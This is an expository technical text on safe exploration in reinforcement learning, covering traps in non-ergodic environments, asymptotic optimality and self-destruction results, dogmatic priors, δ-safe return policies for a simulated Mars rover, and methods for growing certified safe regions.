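Most theoretical guarantees for agents that learn in MDPs assume an ergodic environment, which rules out Hell. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) cites a result that no algorithm can guarantee a regret much below √(D × S × A × T) over T steps. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and D is the diameter, the average time the best policy needs to travel between the two states that are hardest to connect. When D is finite, known algorithms have regret that also grows with the square root of T, so a run 100 times as long has only about ten times the regret. If there is a trap, D is infinite and a bound of this kind gives no guarantee.

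Leike and colleagues need a weaker condition, called recoverability. They compare an agent that has followed the best policy from the start with one that has followed the worst policy for t − 1 steps and then switches to the best. The environment is recoverable if the difference between the two agents' future prospects shrinks to zero as t grows. Leike and colleagues prove that under this condition the regret of Thompson sampling grows more slowly than T. An agent that uses Thompson sampling draws one environment at random from its belief, acts for a while as if it were the true one, and then draws again. In Heaven or Hell, with equal belief in A and B, this amounts to tossing the coin. Heaven or Hell is not recoverable, because an agent in Hell forever gets one unit of reward less per step than an agent in Heaven.

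A better algorithm does not remove the need for some condition of this kind. Hutter (2002), in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, considered agents that maximise expected reward under a belief that covers a whole class of environments. Such an agent approaches the best possible average reward in every environment of the class if any single policy can. A policy like this exists for ergodic MDPs but not for the pair A and B, so the difficulty there comes from the environments rather than the algorithm.

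Training programs also often reset the agent to its starting state after every attempt, which is easy in a simulator. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) explains that without resets, an agent is certain to enter an irreversible state eventually if every step carries at least some fixed risk of doing so. A reset every 100 steps stops one failure from spoiling the rest of the run, though it does not make any single step safer.

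Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) point out in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that the ergodic assumption is worse than most simplifications. An algorithm designed for Gaussian noise often does only slightly worse on real noise, but one designed as if every mistake were reversible may fail catastrophically, because the assumption rules out catastrophe.

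Theorists can also keep the trap and change how they judge the agent. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) compare the agent at each moment with the best policy from its current situation. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if its shortfall against that policy goes to zero, and weakly asymptotically optimal if its average shortfall over time goes to zero. The robot at the bottom of the lift shaft has no shortfall, because even the best policy from there collects nothing. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that an agent stuck in a "hell" state counts as optimal, which they regard as a seemingly unavoidable consequence of learning in non-ergodic environments.

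In 2000, Hutter had already defended a similar way of counting, in which choosing the wrong door is one error rather than the loss of T rewards. He thought it unfair to blame someone too much for a single wrong decision made with too little information. This is reasonable for grading the agent's skill, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to switch the robot on, because the robot in the shaft gets the same grade as the robot in the office.

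### Why an agent that tries everything destroys itself

Asymptotic optimality is a lenient standard because past mistakes don't count against the agent. Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent that meets this standard in a dangerous environment will still end up destroyed or incapacitated.

They begin with the definition. At every step the agent receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The value V of a policy is its expected future reward, with later rewards counting for less, scaled so that a value of 1 means the maximum reward for ever. The agent does not rule out any environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. It is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment and with probability 1,

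V*(h) − V^π(h) → 0

as the history h grows longer. V*(h) is the value of the best policy from that history onwards, and V^π(h) is the value of the agent's own policy.

The next assumption, called No Heaven, is that the agent's value in the true environment never approaches 1. The agent may receive the maximum reward now and then, even infinitely often, but not throughout most of the future that it cares about. Few real tasks would violate this assumption.

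The third step shows that the agent must keep trying everything. Suppose the delivery robot earns about 0.5 per step and returns to the landing for ever, but crosses it only 20 times. Now imagine a second environment that is identical until the 21st crossing, after which the reward is 1 for ever. This environment is absurd but computable, so the robot's guarantee has to hold there too. Because the robot never makes the 21st crossing, it receives the same observations in both environments and behaves the same way. In the second one, however, the robot could get a value of 1 by crossing on any later visit to the landing, while its actual behaviour gives about 0.5. This gap never closes, which contradicts the guarantee. The same argument rules out every other finite number of crossings, so the robot must cross infinitely often. Cohen and colleagues extend this result from single actions to any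 computable behaviour of any fixed length, started in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring.

The last step concerns events. An event is accessible if, for some ε above zero, a fixed behaviour brings it about with probability at least ε from some recurring situation. By the previous step, the agent carries out that behaviour infinitely often. The probability that the event has not happened after n separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)^n, which goes to zero as n grows. On the polished floor, ε is 0.1, and the chance of avoiding a fall over 100 crossings is about 0.003%. Every event therefore either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1.

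One such event is the agent's destruction. If the agent is never destroyed, it must reach a point after which it has no recurring opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated and compare it to a patient in a mental hospital whose carers have taken away the pens. The delivery robot, for example, might become incapacitated by getting stuck in a storeroom and never seeing the landing again.

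A weaker version of the theorem holds for weakly asymptotically optimal agents. It covers events that the agent could cause from situations that take up a lasting share of its time.

One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough up. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to try it to find out. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question and might be missing out all the time.

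The theorem would apply to nothing if no agent could meet the standard. Lattimore and Hutter had shown that no deterministic policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal under ordinary discounting, but a randomised policy remained possible. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) constructed one in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*. Their agent, Inq, explores with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn, and it meets the standard provided that it does not look further and further ahead as it ages. Like all the asymptotically optimal agents the researchers knew of, Inq tries everything even when the No Heaven assumption is false.

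### What the theorem does not cover

The theorem applies to an infinite lifetime and doesn't predict when the robot will fall. Suppose the robot crosses the landing on its t-th visit with probability 1/t, so that it explores less and less but never stops, and each crossing has a 10% chance of being fatal. The robot is certain to fall eventually, but it has about a 24% chance of being intact after a million visits and about 6% after a trillion. For a machine that will run for ten years, the theorem alone gives little information about the odds of a fall.

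The theorem also applies only to agents that cannot exclude any computable environment in advance. If the designers can rule out that a 21st crossing unlocks unlimited reward, the robot has no reason to keep crossing. The theorem does not cover agents that leave exploration to someone else, such as Mentee, which Cohen and colleagues propose in the same paper. The result is harmless where destruction was never possible. A chess program that cannot destroy itself satisfies the theorem trivially, without being incapacitated in the ordinary sense.

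The theorem covers good events as well as bad ones, so if the agent survives long enough, it will make every discovery that stays within its reach.

The theorem does not apply to an agent that gives up the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that weighs possible environments by their probability and maximises expected reward. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or else it never gives a reward. The agent initially assigns probability 1/2 to action 1 never giving a reward, and its discount factor is 0.9. Trying action 1 once at the start has an expected value of 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent should explore early. If it tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that action 1 never gives a reward is 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.455, so it is better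 never to explore again.

This agent may miss a better reward. Cohen and colleagues think its behaviour is reasonable, but that depends entirely on the belief it started with.

### A fear that the agent never tests

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how badly such a belief can mislead an agent. The paper studies AIXI, a theoretical agent defined by Hutter, which begins with a belief that gives some weight to every computable environment and always takes the action with the highest expected reward under that belief. No computer could run AIXI exactly, but the result also applies to more limited agents that reason the same way.

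The construction starts from any ordinary belief of this kind and any computable policy π, however foolish. Here π is "always take the detour". The construction adds one more environment, ν, which behaves exactly as the ordinary belief predicts while the agent follows π, but gives no reward ever again after the first deviation. In the new belief, ν has weight 1/2 and the ordinary belief has weight ε/2, where ε is a small number.

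While the agent follows π, both parts of its belief make the same predictions, so no observation can change the weight on ν from 1/(1 + ε). Deviating from π is worth 0 if ν is true and at most 1 if it is not, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. The agent will therefore follow π for as long as it expects more than ε from doing so. With ε = 0.05, the agent is about 95% sure that deviating leads to ruin, and it follows π whenever it expects π to earn more than 5% of the maximum reward. Leike and Hutter call this belief the dogmatic prior.

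The agent learns from what it sees, and its predictions of its own rewards converge to the truth, but it never collects evidence about the actions it avoids. In an example from Leike and Hutter, an agent predicts a sequence of bits and receives a reward for each correct answer. A policy that gets every third bit right earns an average of 1/3, and a dogmatic agent can follow it for ever, although random guessing would earn 1/2.

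A planner that assigns a value of 0 to every alternative has computed those values from the true dynamics. The dogmatic agent reaches nearly the same values from an assumption that it could test only by taking the action it avoids. The assumption may be correct, but the agent's experience would be the same either way.

Leike and Hutter regard the dogmatic prior as unnatural, and it is an extreme case. A less extreme prior can have the same effect if the possible gain is modest. Suppose the robot earns 0.5 per step by taking the detour, and crossing would permanently change this to 0.6 if the floor is sound and to 0 if it is not. The robot will always detour if it puts the probability of ruin above 1/6, because at 1/6 the expected reward from crossing is 0.6 × 5/6 = 0.5 per step. That would be the right choice if someone had measured the risk. If the estimate is only a guess, the robot will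 never correct it, because it never crosses.

The result has exceptions. Permanent ruin cannot deter an agent that cares only about its next reward. In the class of ergodic MDPs, no ruin is permanent, so an agent neither faces a trap nor wrongly expects one. An agent in this class learns to act optimally if it looks further and further ahead.

Leike and Hutter mention that designers can add an extra exploration component, which makes the agent try actions it would otherwise avoid because of its beliefs. But such an agent has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. The destruction theorem covers agents with that component, so fixing the agent's failure to explore leads to its destruction instead. In an online discussion of the result, *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid*, a commenter suggests an early learning phase in which an operator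 overrides the agent and forces it to take varied actions, so that it finds out that it is not in Hell. This works if the operator knows that those actions are harmless, but otherwise the operator risks forcing the agent into the ruinous action.

### Three kinds of assumption that make safe learning possible

No algorithm solves Heaven or Hell as it stands, so researchers have to change the problem. Plaut and colleagues sort the existing approaches into three kinds.

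The most common assumption is that the agent can repair any error. This includes resets and environments in which every state is reachable. Plaut and colleagues also include judging the agent only from where it has ended up, although this ignores the damage without repairing it. If the robot can climb out of the shaft in d steps, it can try one door, come back if necessary and take the other. Its regret is then about d, however long it works.

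A smaller body of work gives the agent prior knowledge. Some researchers assume that it knows from the start exactly which actions cause a catastrophe. Others assume that it knows one fully safe policy and gets periodic resets. In Heaven or Hell, this knowledge would be a label on one of the doors. The dogmatic prior shows that a false label can do lasting harm without causing an accident. If a robot wrongly fears a door, it never opens that door and so never discovers the error, as it would if it had wrongly trusted the door.

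The least common approach is for the agent to ask a mentor, who shows which action they would take. In Heaven or Hell, one question is enough to identify the safe action. Plaut and colleagues prove a guarantee for agents with a mentor in environments with irreversible errors and infinitely many states.

Labels and mentors can be useful without being perfect. If either points to the wrong door once in 1,000 cases, the robot's expected regret is T/1,000. That is 500 times smaller than the regret from tossing a coin, but it still grows in proportion to T.

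## A Mars rover that must be able to return

An agent facing two identical doors has no evidence about which one is safe, but a rover at the rim of a crater can see part of the slope, and its designers know roughly how steep a slope it can climb. Moldovan and Abbeel use this kind of knowledge to let an agent explore an environment where some mistakes are permanent. Their agent may go anywhere as long as it will probably be able to get back.

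People often learn this way. Moldovan and Abbeel describe a novice pilot of a model helicopter who lifts it slightly, puts it down, and keeps it low enough to land safely if the engine stops.

### What makes an outing safe

The rover starts at a home state, s₀, and follows an outbound policy, π_out. At some step N its operators recall it, perhaps because its power is running low, and it switches to a return policy, π_back. It doesn't know the transition dynamics T, but it has a belief about them. The outbound policy is δ-safe if some single return policy satisfies

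E_T [ E_S [ probability that π_back reaches s₀ from S under T ] ] ≥ δ.

Here S is the state the rover is in when the recall comes. The inner average is over the states the outbound policy may have taken it to by then, and the outer average is over the dynamics that the belief allows. The user chooses the safety level δ. At δ = 0.98, the user accepts a 2% chance that the rover cannot come home. Moldovan and Abbeel consider δ = 1 too strict for most environments, because there is nearly always a tiny chance of a breakdown.

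For convenience, they assume that the recall has the same small probability of coming at every step, although a fixed deadline also works. The condition therefore only has to hold on average over recall times, not for each one.

### Simpler definitions that fail

A designer cannot always label states and actions as safe or unsafe and forbid the unsafe ones, because their safety can depend on what the rover does next. Moldovan and Abbeel show this with an example, which we can put in the rover's terms. From home, the only way out leads to a ledge with probability 0.8 and traps the rover for good with probability 0.2. From the ledge, the rover can shuttle to a nearby spot and back at no risk, or it can try a loose slope, which leaves it on the ledge with probability 0.9 and traps it with probability 0.1. A rover that shuttles has an 80% chance of getting home whenever the recall comes. A rover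 that keeps trying the slope is certain to end up trapped. Both policies take the same way out and use the same ledge, so neither the way out nor the ledge is safe or unsafe in itself.

Forbidding the loose slope would be stricter than necessary. If the user requires a return probability of at least δ = 0.7, the rover can try the slope once, which leaves a 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 chance of return, but not twice, which leaves 0.648. The chance of return also depends on how long the rover stays out. A policy of always trying the slope has about an 8% chance of return if the chance of recall at each step is 1%, and 86% if it is 50%, because the rover is then usually recalled before it gets trapped.

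Even a planner with a correct table has this problem whenever it tolerates some risk, because the example does not depend on unknown dynamics. At δ = 1 the problem disappears, because the rover may never take an action that could trap it. The designer can then use a fixed set of allowed state-action pairs, as most later methods do.

The next definition fails only when the agent does not know its environment. It requires that, for each environment the belief allows, some return policy works. Suppose the rover can drive into a basin with two exits. One leads home and the other is a trap, and each exit is equally likely to be the trap. A return route exists either way, so this definition counts the trip as perfectly safe. But as with the two doors in Heaven or Hell, no single policy gets the rover home more than half the time. The δ-safe condition avoids this error because it requires the same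 return policy for all the possible dynamics. If the rover could back out of the wrong exit, a policy of trying both would always succeed, and the trip would be safe.

Planning with the average of the possible dynamics also fails, as in the earlier fire door example. A version of Moldovan and Abbeel's example has three places, A, B and C, one action, "drive on", and two equally likely environments. Driving on always takes the rover from A to B. In the first environment, it takes the rover back to A from either B or C. In the second, it takes the rover from B to C, where the rover then stays. A rover that starts at A and keeps driving therefore has a 50% chance of never returning. In the averaged model, it always returns eventually, because that model in effect picks a new environment at random at every step.

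### Why the condition is hard to check

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether δ-safe policies exist is NP-hard in general, meaning it is at least as hard as a large family of problems that no known method solves quickly when they are large.

The proof turns one of these puzzles, 3SAT, into a rover's journey home. A 3SAT puzzle has a list of variables, each true or false, and a list of clauses with three alternatives each, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The question is whether some assignment of values satisfies every clause. The way home crosses one valley for each clause, and each valley has three tracks, one for each alternative. The rover can enter any track but can leave at the far end only if that track's alternative is true. The rover's belief gives every assignment the same probability. Once the rover has driven to the far side of the valleys, it has some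 chance of getting home exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast method for telling whether that chance is above zero would therefore solve 3SAT. With 100 variables, there are about 10^30 possible environments.

The problem is hard because one variable can govern tracks in many valleys. If all the tracks were independent, the rover could take the most reliable track in each valley and multiply the probabilities. The proof concerns one particular outing. A rover that can stay at home always has at least one safe policy, so the hard part is to tell whether it can safely go anywhere.

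### A pessimistic estimate of getting home

Since the exact probability of return is too hard to compute, Moldovan and Abbeel constrain a lower bound on it. They plan with the averaged dynamics but subtract a penalty for every action whose effect is uncertain. The penalty is the sum, over all possible next states, of how far each state's true probability is expected to fall short of its average. For a move that either always works, with probability p, or never does, the penalty is 2p(1 − p). It is zero when the rover is certain whether the move works and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when p is 0.5. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that, with these penalties, the probability of return computed from the averaged model never exceeds the exact one.

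Suppose the rover has to get home through a door that either always opens, with probability p, or never does. If it keeps pushing, its estimated chance of return, v, satisfies

v = p + (1 − p)v − 2p(1 − p),

which gives v = 2p − 1. For the fire door, p is 0.5, so the estimate is 0. In general, the estimated chance of failure, 2(1 − p), is twice the true one.

This makes the rover more cautious than the user asked for. In one of Moldovan and Abbeel's examples, the way back crosses an unseen square that could have any of five equally likely heights, one of which would block the rover. The true chance of return is 0.8, but the estimate is 0.6. If the user sets δ = 0.7, the algorithm rejects the trip even though its true chance of return is high enough.

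The algorithm first computes the return policy with the best pessimistic estimate of the chance of return from every state. It then looks for the outbound policy that would gather the most information while keeping the estimated chance of return at or above δ. The rover takes one step, updates its belief and plans again. Each plan takes only slightly more computation than planning in a known environment. An earlier workshop paper by Moldovan and Abbeel proposes ignoring exploration and maximising safety if no outing meets the safety level.

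Each new plan treats the rover's current position as home. This is harmless at δ = 1, because a chain of certain returns leads back to the start. When δ is below 1, each plan can add a new risk of not being able to return. If the rover took a 2% risk 100 times, its chance of being able to retrace its route would be 0.98^100, or about 13%. This is unlikely in practice because the bound is pessimistic, but the guarantee covers each plan separately and not the whole mission.

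### Learning about a place before entering it

All of this would be useless if the rover could learn about a slope only by driving down it. Theorists usually assume that uncertainty about one action is independent of uncertainty about every other, because this simplifies the calculations. Under this assumption, the rover learns nothing about the climb back from a successful descent and has to attempt the climb to find out whether it can make it. Every new descent then carries the same risk as an unmarked door.

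Moldovan and Abbeel therefore allow beliefs in which the uncertainties are correlated. In their experiments, the unknown is the height of the ground. The height of one square helps determine whether the rover can enter it from each neighbouring square and whether it can get out again, so a single look from the rim can show whether many moves are possible, including the climb back. According to the workshop paper, correlations also let an agent make informed guesses about places it has not seen from the properties of their neighbours.

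This works because the rover has to learn the map but already knows the rule for working out possible moves from the terrain's heights. If the designers have overestimated the slope it can climb, it can get stuck even when its beliefs about the terrain are accurate.

### The 2012 experiments

In the first experiment, a simulated agent explored square grids in which each cell had a random height from 1 to 5. The agent could drop any distance but climb only one level at a time, and it saw the heights of the surrounding cells when it entered a cell. Moldovan and Abbeel compared their method with versions of R-max, a standard algorithm that gives an agent a bonus for visiting unfamiliar places. They ran 1,000 trials on 10 × 10 grids and fewer on larger grids, down to 20 on 40 × 40 grids.

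The safe explorer uncovered more of the map than the ordinary ones, a somewhat counterintuitive result. This happened because the ordinary explorers soon dropped into places they couldn't climb out of, and then had nothing left to explore. The safe explorer also revised its judgements. In one run, it rejected a move because it found no way back, then made the move after seeing more of the map.

The second experiment simulated a rover modelled on the Mars Science Laboratory (Curiosity). Instructions from Earth took 16.6 minutes to arrive, during which the rover could travel about 20 metres, so it had to find its own way. The terrain was a real area of Mars, 2 km by 1 km, mapped from orbit and divided into 20-metre squares. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees without slipping. It could measure heights from a distance, with an error of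 about 2 cm at 20 metres and 10 cm at 100 metres.

The table shows the results after 15,000 steps. The middle column shows how much the entropy of the height map fell, which measures how much uncertainty about the terrain the rover removed.

| Safety level δ | Uncertainty removed | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
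| No safety constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

Even at the strictest of these levels, the rover learned 2.4 times as much as an unconstrained rover, which quickly got stuck in a crater. A rover that applied the 0.98 limit to the averaged dynamics, without the penalties, did as badly as the unconstrained one. At δ = 1, safe exploration was impossible because the rover could never be certain of any height.

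These results support the claim that a rover in this terrain learns more if it keeps a way back. They are weaker evidence about safety, because Moldovan and Abbeel show only one simulated map for each setting and do not report how often the rover lost its way back at each value of δ. For the large gain at δ = 0.70, the rover was allowed up to a 30% risk of losing its way back.

### Practising where mistakes are harmless

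Some agents do not know how their observations determine what they can do. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2020) describes a method that lets an agent learn the dynamics somewhere harmless and apply them elsewhere. The paper's example is Philippe Petit, who walked a tightrope between two 1,000-foot buildings in 1974. Anyone planning such a walk would first practise on a similar rope a few feet off the ground.

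The designers give the agent an analogy between state-action pairs. A step forward from the third metre of the practice rope corresponds to a step forward from the third metre of the real one. The analogy also matches the possible next states and limits how much their probabilities can differ. If the limit is zero, everything the agent learns on the practice rope holds on the real one. The agent starts in a set of state-action pairs that it knows to be safe and can move around freely. It plans an optimistic route to its goal, and if it cannot yet establish that the route is safe, it practises the corresponding actions inside the safe set. It takes the route only when it has established that every step is safe and leaves a way back.

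The agent also has to know every possible result of an action before taking it. This would be impossible if some results could be arbitrarily rare, so Roderick and colleagues assume a known minimum probability, τ, for any possible result. If τ = 0.01 and a fall is possible, an agent that practises the step 500 times has less than a 1% chance of never falling. The method also requires the probabilities along a return path to differ by at most τ/4 from those of some practised actions. A result that is impossible on the practice rope then has a probability of at most τ/4 on the real one, which is below the minimum, so it must be impossible there too.

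The resulting guarantee is stronger than the rover's. With high probability, the agent never takes a dangerous action, however long it runs. Roderick and colleagues stress that a separate guarantee for each step would be much weaker.

Roderick and colleagues tested the analogy-based method on a grid of islands surrounded by dangerous cells and on a simple platform game. Three algorithms that ignored safety entered averages of 85, 915 and 5,016 unsafe states on the grid, and 83, 768 and 542 in the game. The analogy-based method entered none in either. Other algorithms that the researchers restricted to the same safe set also entered none, but took many more poor actions before learning a good policy.

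Outside a simulation, the guarantee depends on the analogy being accurate. A rope a thousand feet up sways in winds that never reach a practice rope. If the designers still set the permitted difference between the two ropes to zero, the agent will conclude that the real rope is safe after any amount of practice in still air. It can discover the error only by walking on the real rope.

Other researchers assume that similar states respond similarly, instead of using the analogy. Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues (2019) apply this assumption to environments with unknown but non-random dynamics in *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*. Their robot takes an action only if it can recover from every result it has not yet ruled out, so it plans for the worst case instead of relying on a belief. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025),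 the agent also starts from a known safe set and gathers data about unknown dynamics without leaving what it can show to be safe.

The Mars problem is still used to test new methods, as in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026). They ran their method on a 40 × 40 grid from Martian terrain data, where one cell in six was too steep. It finished exploring in 0.79 seconds and never entered an unsafe cell, while a method from 2020 took 10.73 seconds and entered an unsafe cell once. Their guarantee covers the whole run, and the rover must still keep a return route. However, they assume that the rover knows where each move will take it and has to learn only which places are safe and which are rewarding.

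### Coming home after doing damage

A rover might crush a rare mineral deposit or contaminate a site where scientists hoped to find traces of life, and still return. Either outing would count as a success under the δ-safe condition because the rover gets back.

One answer is to record damage in the state, as the delivery robot's state had to record an injured visitor. A rover that has crushed the deposit can then never return to its original home state. But wheel tracks also change the world permanently, and recording every permanent change would forbid nearly everything, so the designer still has to decide which changes count as harm.

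Moldovan and Abbeel did not claim that returning is enough. Their workshop paper says that a household robot should explore without damaging objects or hurting people. It also offers two other definitions of safety, which are staying within a set of states that an expert has approved and keeping the expected reward above a minimum. The 2012 paper notes that users can combine such constraints, each with its own probability. For example, a user could accept a 10% risk of losing the rover but only a 0.1% risk of its leaving the approved set. These constraints answer the objection when someone can list the harmful states and actions in advance. Roderick and colleagues rely on the same kind of list. Their agent knows from the start which actions are immediately dangerous and must avoid them all on its way back.

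If nobody has such a list, the agent must learn what is harmful as well as how to get home. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) studied this problem in part of the same Martian area, divided into one-metre squares. The rover did not know which climbs were too steep, but it could take noisy measurements and assume that heights change smoothly. Each move had to be safe and leave a safe way back. The rover explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach and attempted no unsafe climbs.

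The researchers then removed each requirement in turn. Without the requirement to be able to return, the rover avoided steep climbs but soon reached a place it could not safely leave. Without the safety limit, it drove over the edge of the crater and eventually attempted an unsafe action. The second test somewhat understates what returnability can do, because this rover's model of its own movement treated Mars as flat, so every place seemed to have a way back. Moldovan and Abbeel's rover included the slopes when it calculated its return, but neither rover could have learned from such a calculation that a rock was worth preserving.

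*Safe Stochastic Explorer* extends the idea to damage done to other things. Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) consider robots that must push objects of unknown weight, stability or friction, where safety includes not breaking fragile items or causing spills. The robot must also be able to return only through states it has established as safe, even if it slips by chance. They tested the approach in simulation and on a robot arm. They assume that the robot knows the probabilities of its own movements, that it starts in a state where it can always avoid harm, and that the danger varies smoothly from one state to the next. A fragile vase that feels just like a sturdy one until it breaks would violate the last assumption.

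## A controller that widens its safe region as it learns

*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) describes a controller that uses sets instead of probabilities. For each state and action, it has a set of everything that might happen next, and it takes the action only if nothing in the set can lead to harm. This is a stronger guarantee than the 98% chance of return that the rover's operators accepted, but it can leave the controller with no permitted action, even when it is in no danger.

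### Sets of possible outcomes

In this deterministic environment, a fixed function f determines the next state from the state x and the action u, but the controller does not know f. For each state and action, an uncertain model f̂ gives the set of next states not yet ruled out. The model is well calibrated if this set always contains the true next state, so that f(x, u) ∈ f̂(x, u) for every x and u. The model does not indicate which states in the set are more likely.

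A feasible zone is a set of state-action pairs in which every state satisfies the safety constraint. Every next state that f̂ allows from a pair in the zone must also have at least one action that forms a pair in the zone. A controller that starts in the zone and takes only actions from it can therefore continue indefinitely without breaking the constraint. If f̂ is well calibrated, this also holds in the real environment.

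Two feasible zones together make another feasible zone, so there is always a largest one. To find it, Yang and colleagues give each pair the score γ^N. N is the number of steps until the constraint is broken if the controller acts as well as it can and the worst allowed outcome happens every time, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The score G is 1 where the constraint is already broken, and elsewhere

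G(x, u) = γ × max over x′ in f̂(x, u) of min over u′ of G(x′, u′).

The largest feasible zone is the set of pairs with a score of 0, from which the constraint is never broken. The equation for the score resembles the one for the safety value, but uses the worst case instead of the average. The factor γ ensures that the score's equation has only one solution, whereas the safety value's equation can have many. γ does not change the zone, because the zone depends only on whether a score is zero.

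### A drift that might be too strong

Suppose a cart must stay on a stretch of track from −10 to 10. On each step, its motor moves it by u, which is at most 2 in either direction, and the wind moves it by w, so it goes from position x to x + u + w. The true value of w is always 1.

If the controller knows this, the whole track is safe. At position 10 it sets the motor to −1 or lower, and everywhere else it has at least as wide a range of safe settings.

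If the controller knows only that w lies between −3 and 3, no feasible zone exists. At the highest position in any candidate zone, the drift might be 3, so the controller would need u to be −3 or less to be sure of not going above that position. The motor's limit is −2. Even from the middle of the track, the worst sequence of drifts pushes the cart off the end in nine steps.

If w lies between −1.5 and 1.5, a motor setting of −1.5 is enough at the top, and the whole track is safe again.

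The cart, the motor and the wind were the same in all three cases. A planner that computes a safety value of 0 from the true dynamics has proved that harm will come, but an empty feasible zone shows only that the controller cannot prove any policy safe. The controller also cannot correct this mistake, because it may gather data only inside the zone. If the zone is empty, it gets no data and its sets never shrink. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm then ends in the first round. The dogmatic agent described earlier was stuck because of a strange prior belief, whereas this controller is stuck because its sets, though they contain the true dynamics, are too large.

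Some of this pessimism is avoidable if the designers know that w is constant, because the calculation allows w to change at every step. In that case, one step from the middle with the motor off lands the cart between −3 and 3 and shows exactly what w is. If w is at most 2 in either direction, the motor can hold the cart in place from then on. If w is larger, the cart would have left the track whatever the controller did. The test therefore adds no risk for a cart that is already on the track.

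*Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) adds the agent's current beliefs to the state used in the safety calculation, so that a plan allows for what the agent will learn on the way. In a simulation, a car approached someone crossing the road who might be a pedestrian or a Segway rider. Over 1,000 trials, the policy that allowed for learning never failed and took 4.73 seconds on average. A policy that guarded against both possibilities throughout also never failed, but took 6.27 seconds. An optimistic policy that acted on the likelier possibility took 4.49 seconds but failed in 11% of trials.

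The faster policy assumes the person never does something that only a type the car considers very unlikely would do. When simulated people broke this assumption, the faster policy failed in 3.3% of trials, while the policy that guarded against everything still never failed.

### How the zone grows

Suppose the designers have measured the drift at positions between −8 and 8 and know that it is 1 there. Beyond that, they still know only that it lies between −3 and 3. The largest feasible zone now covers the positions from −8 to 8, so the controller can start there.

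Yang and colleagues' algorithm, safe equilibrium exploration, repeats two steps. It computes the largest feasible zone under the current model, then gathers data on every state-action pair in that zone. The data shrink the model's set of possible next states for each of those pairs to the one true next state. The smaller sets may allow a larger zone, which provides more data. The loop stops when a round changes neither the zone nor the model, which they call the equilibrium. The sets never grow and the zone never shrinks, so with finitely many states and actions the loop always reaches this point.

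Yang and colleagues prove that if a zone is already the largest possible under one model, a second model can allow it to expand only by ruling out some outcome for a state-action pair outside the zone. The controller can collect data only inside the zone, so the zone can grow only if those data also rule out an outcome for some pair outside it.

This relies on the assumption that the environment is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that nearby inputs have nearby effects. The distance between f(x₁, u₁) and f(x₂, u₂) is at most a fixed number L times the distance between (x₁, u₁) and (x₂, u₂).

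Suppose the designers set L to 2 for the cart. With the motor at −2, the cart moves from 8 to 7. Position 9 is one unit away, so with the same motor setting the cart must go from there to somewhere within 2 units of 7, and thus no higher than 9. The original set allowed it to reach 10. Every position up to 9 now has a safe action, and the zone grows to include them. In the next round, the controller sees the cart move from 9 to 8 and can conclude that from 10 it will go no higher than 10. The zone then covers the whole track. (At the lower end, where the wind pushes the cart inwards, one round is enough.)

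If the designers set L to 4, each observation is less informative and the upper edge moves by only a third of a unit per round. On a grid of whole-number positions, the edge does not move, because the cart might go from 9 to 10 and from 10 to 11. With no limit on L, observations at 8 cannot rule out a gale just beyond it.

The theorem by Yang and colleagues requires only a known link between the inside and outside of the zone, although they say that only some form of continuity can carry information out of it. For example, if the drift is known to be constant, one observation determines it everywhere. The analogy between a practice rope and a real one, in the work of Roderick and colleagues, was another such link.

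*Safely Learning Dynamical Systems* (Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2023) mostly assumes that each number in the next state is a weighted sum of the numbers in the current state, with unknown weights. In one example, the state is a pair of numbers, p and q, that must both stay between 1 and 3. The next p is ap + bq and the next q is cp + dq. The designers know only that a and d lie between 1 and 2, and that b and c lie between 0 and 1.

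At first, (1, 1) is the only starting point that is certain to stay within the limits for one step, because the largest possible weights take both numbers to exactly 3. From there the system moves to (1, 2). So c + d = 2 and a + b = 1, which is possible only if a = 1 and b = 0. This makes (2, 1) a safe starting point, since the next p is 2 and the next q is between 2 and 3. The system moves to (2, 3), which gives c = 1 and d = 1, so all four weights are now known. Anyone who had to choose the starting points in advance would have been limited to (1, 1) and could not have learned all four weights. For systems of this kind, Ahmadi and colleagues' algorithm either finds the weights safely or proves that safe learning is impossible from the given starting knowledge. A designer can use that proof to see that the obstacle is the lack of knowledge, not the system.

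### Why the exact calculation is too slow

The cart's controller compared outcomes two at a time. Using everything that continuity implies is harder, because the outcomes at all inputs must be compatible at once.

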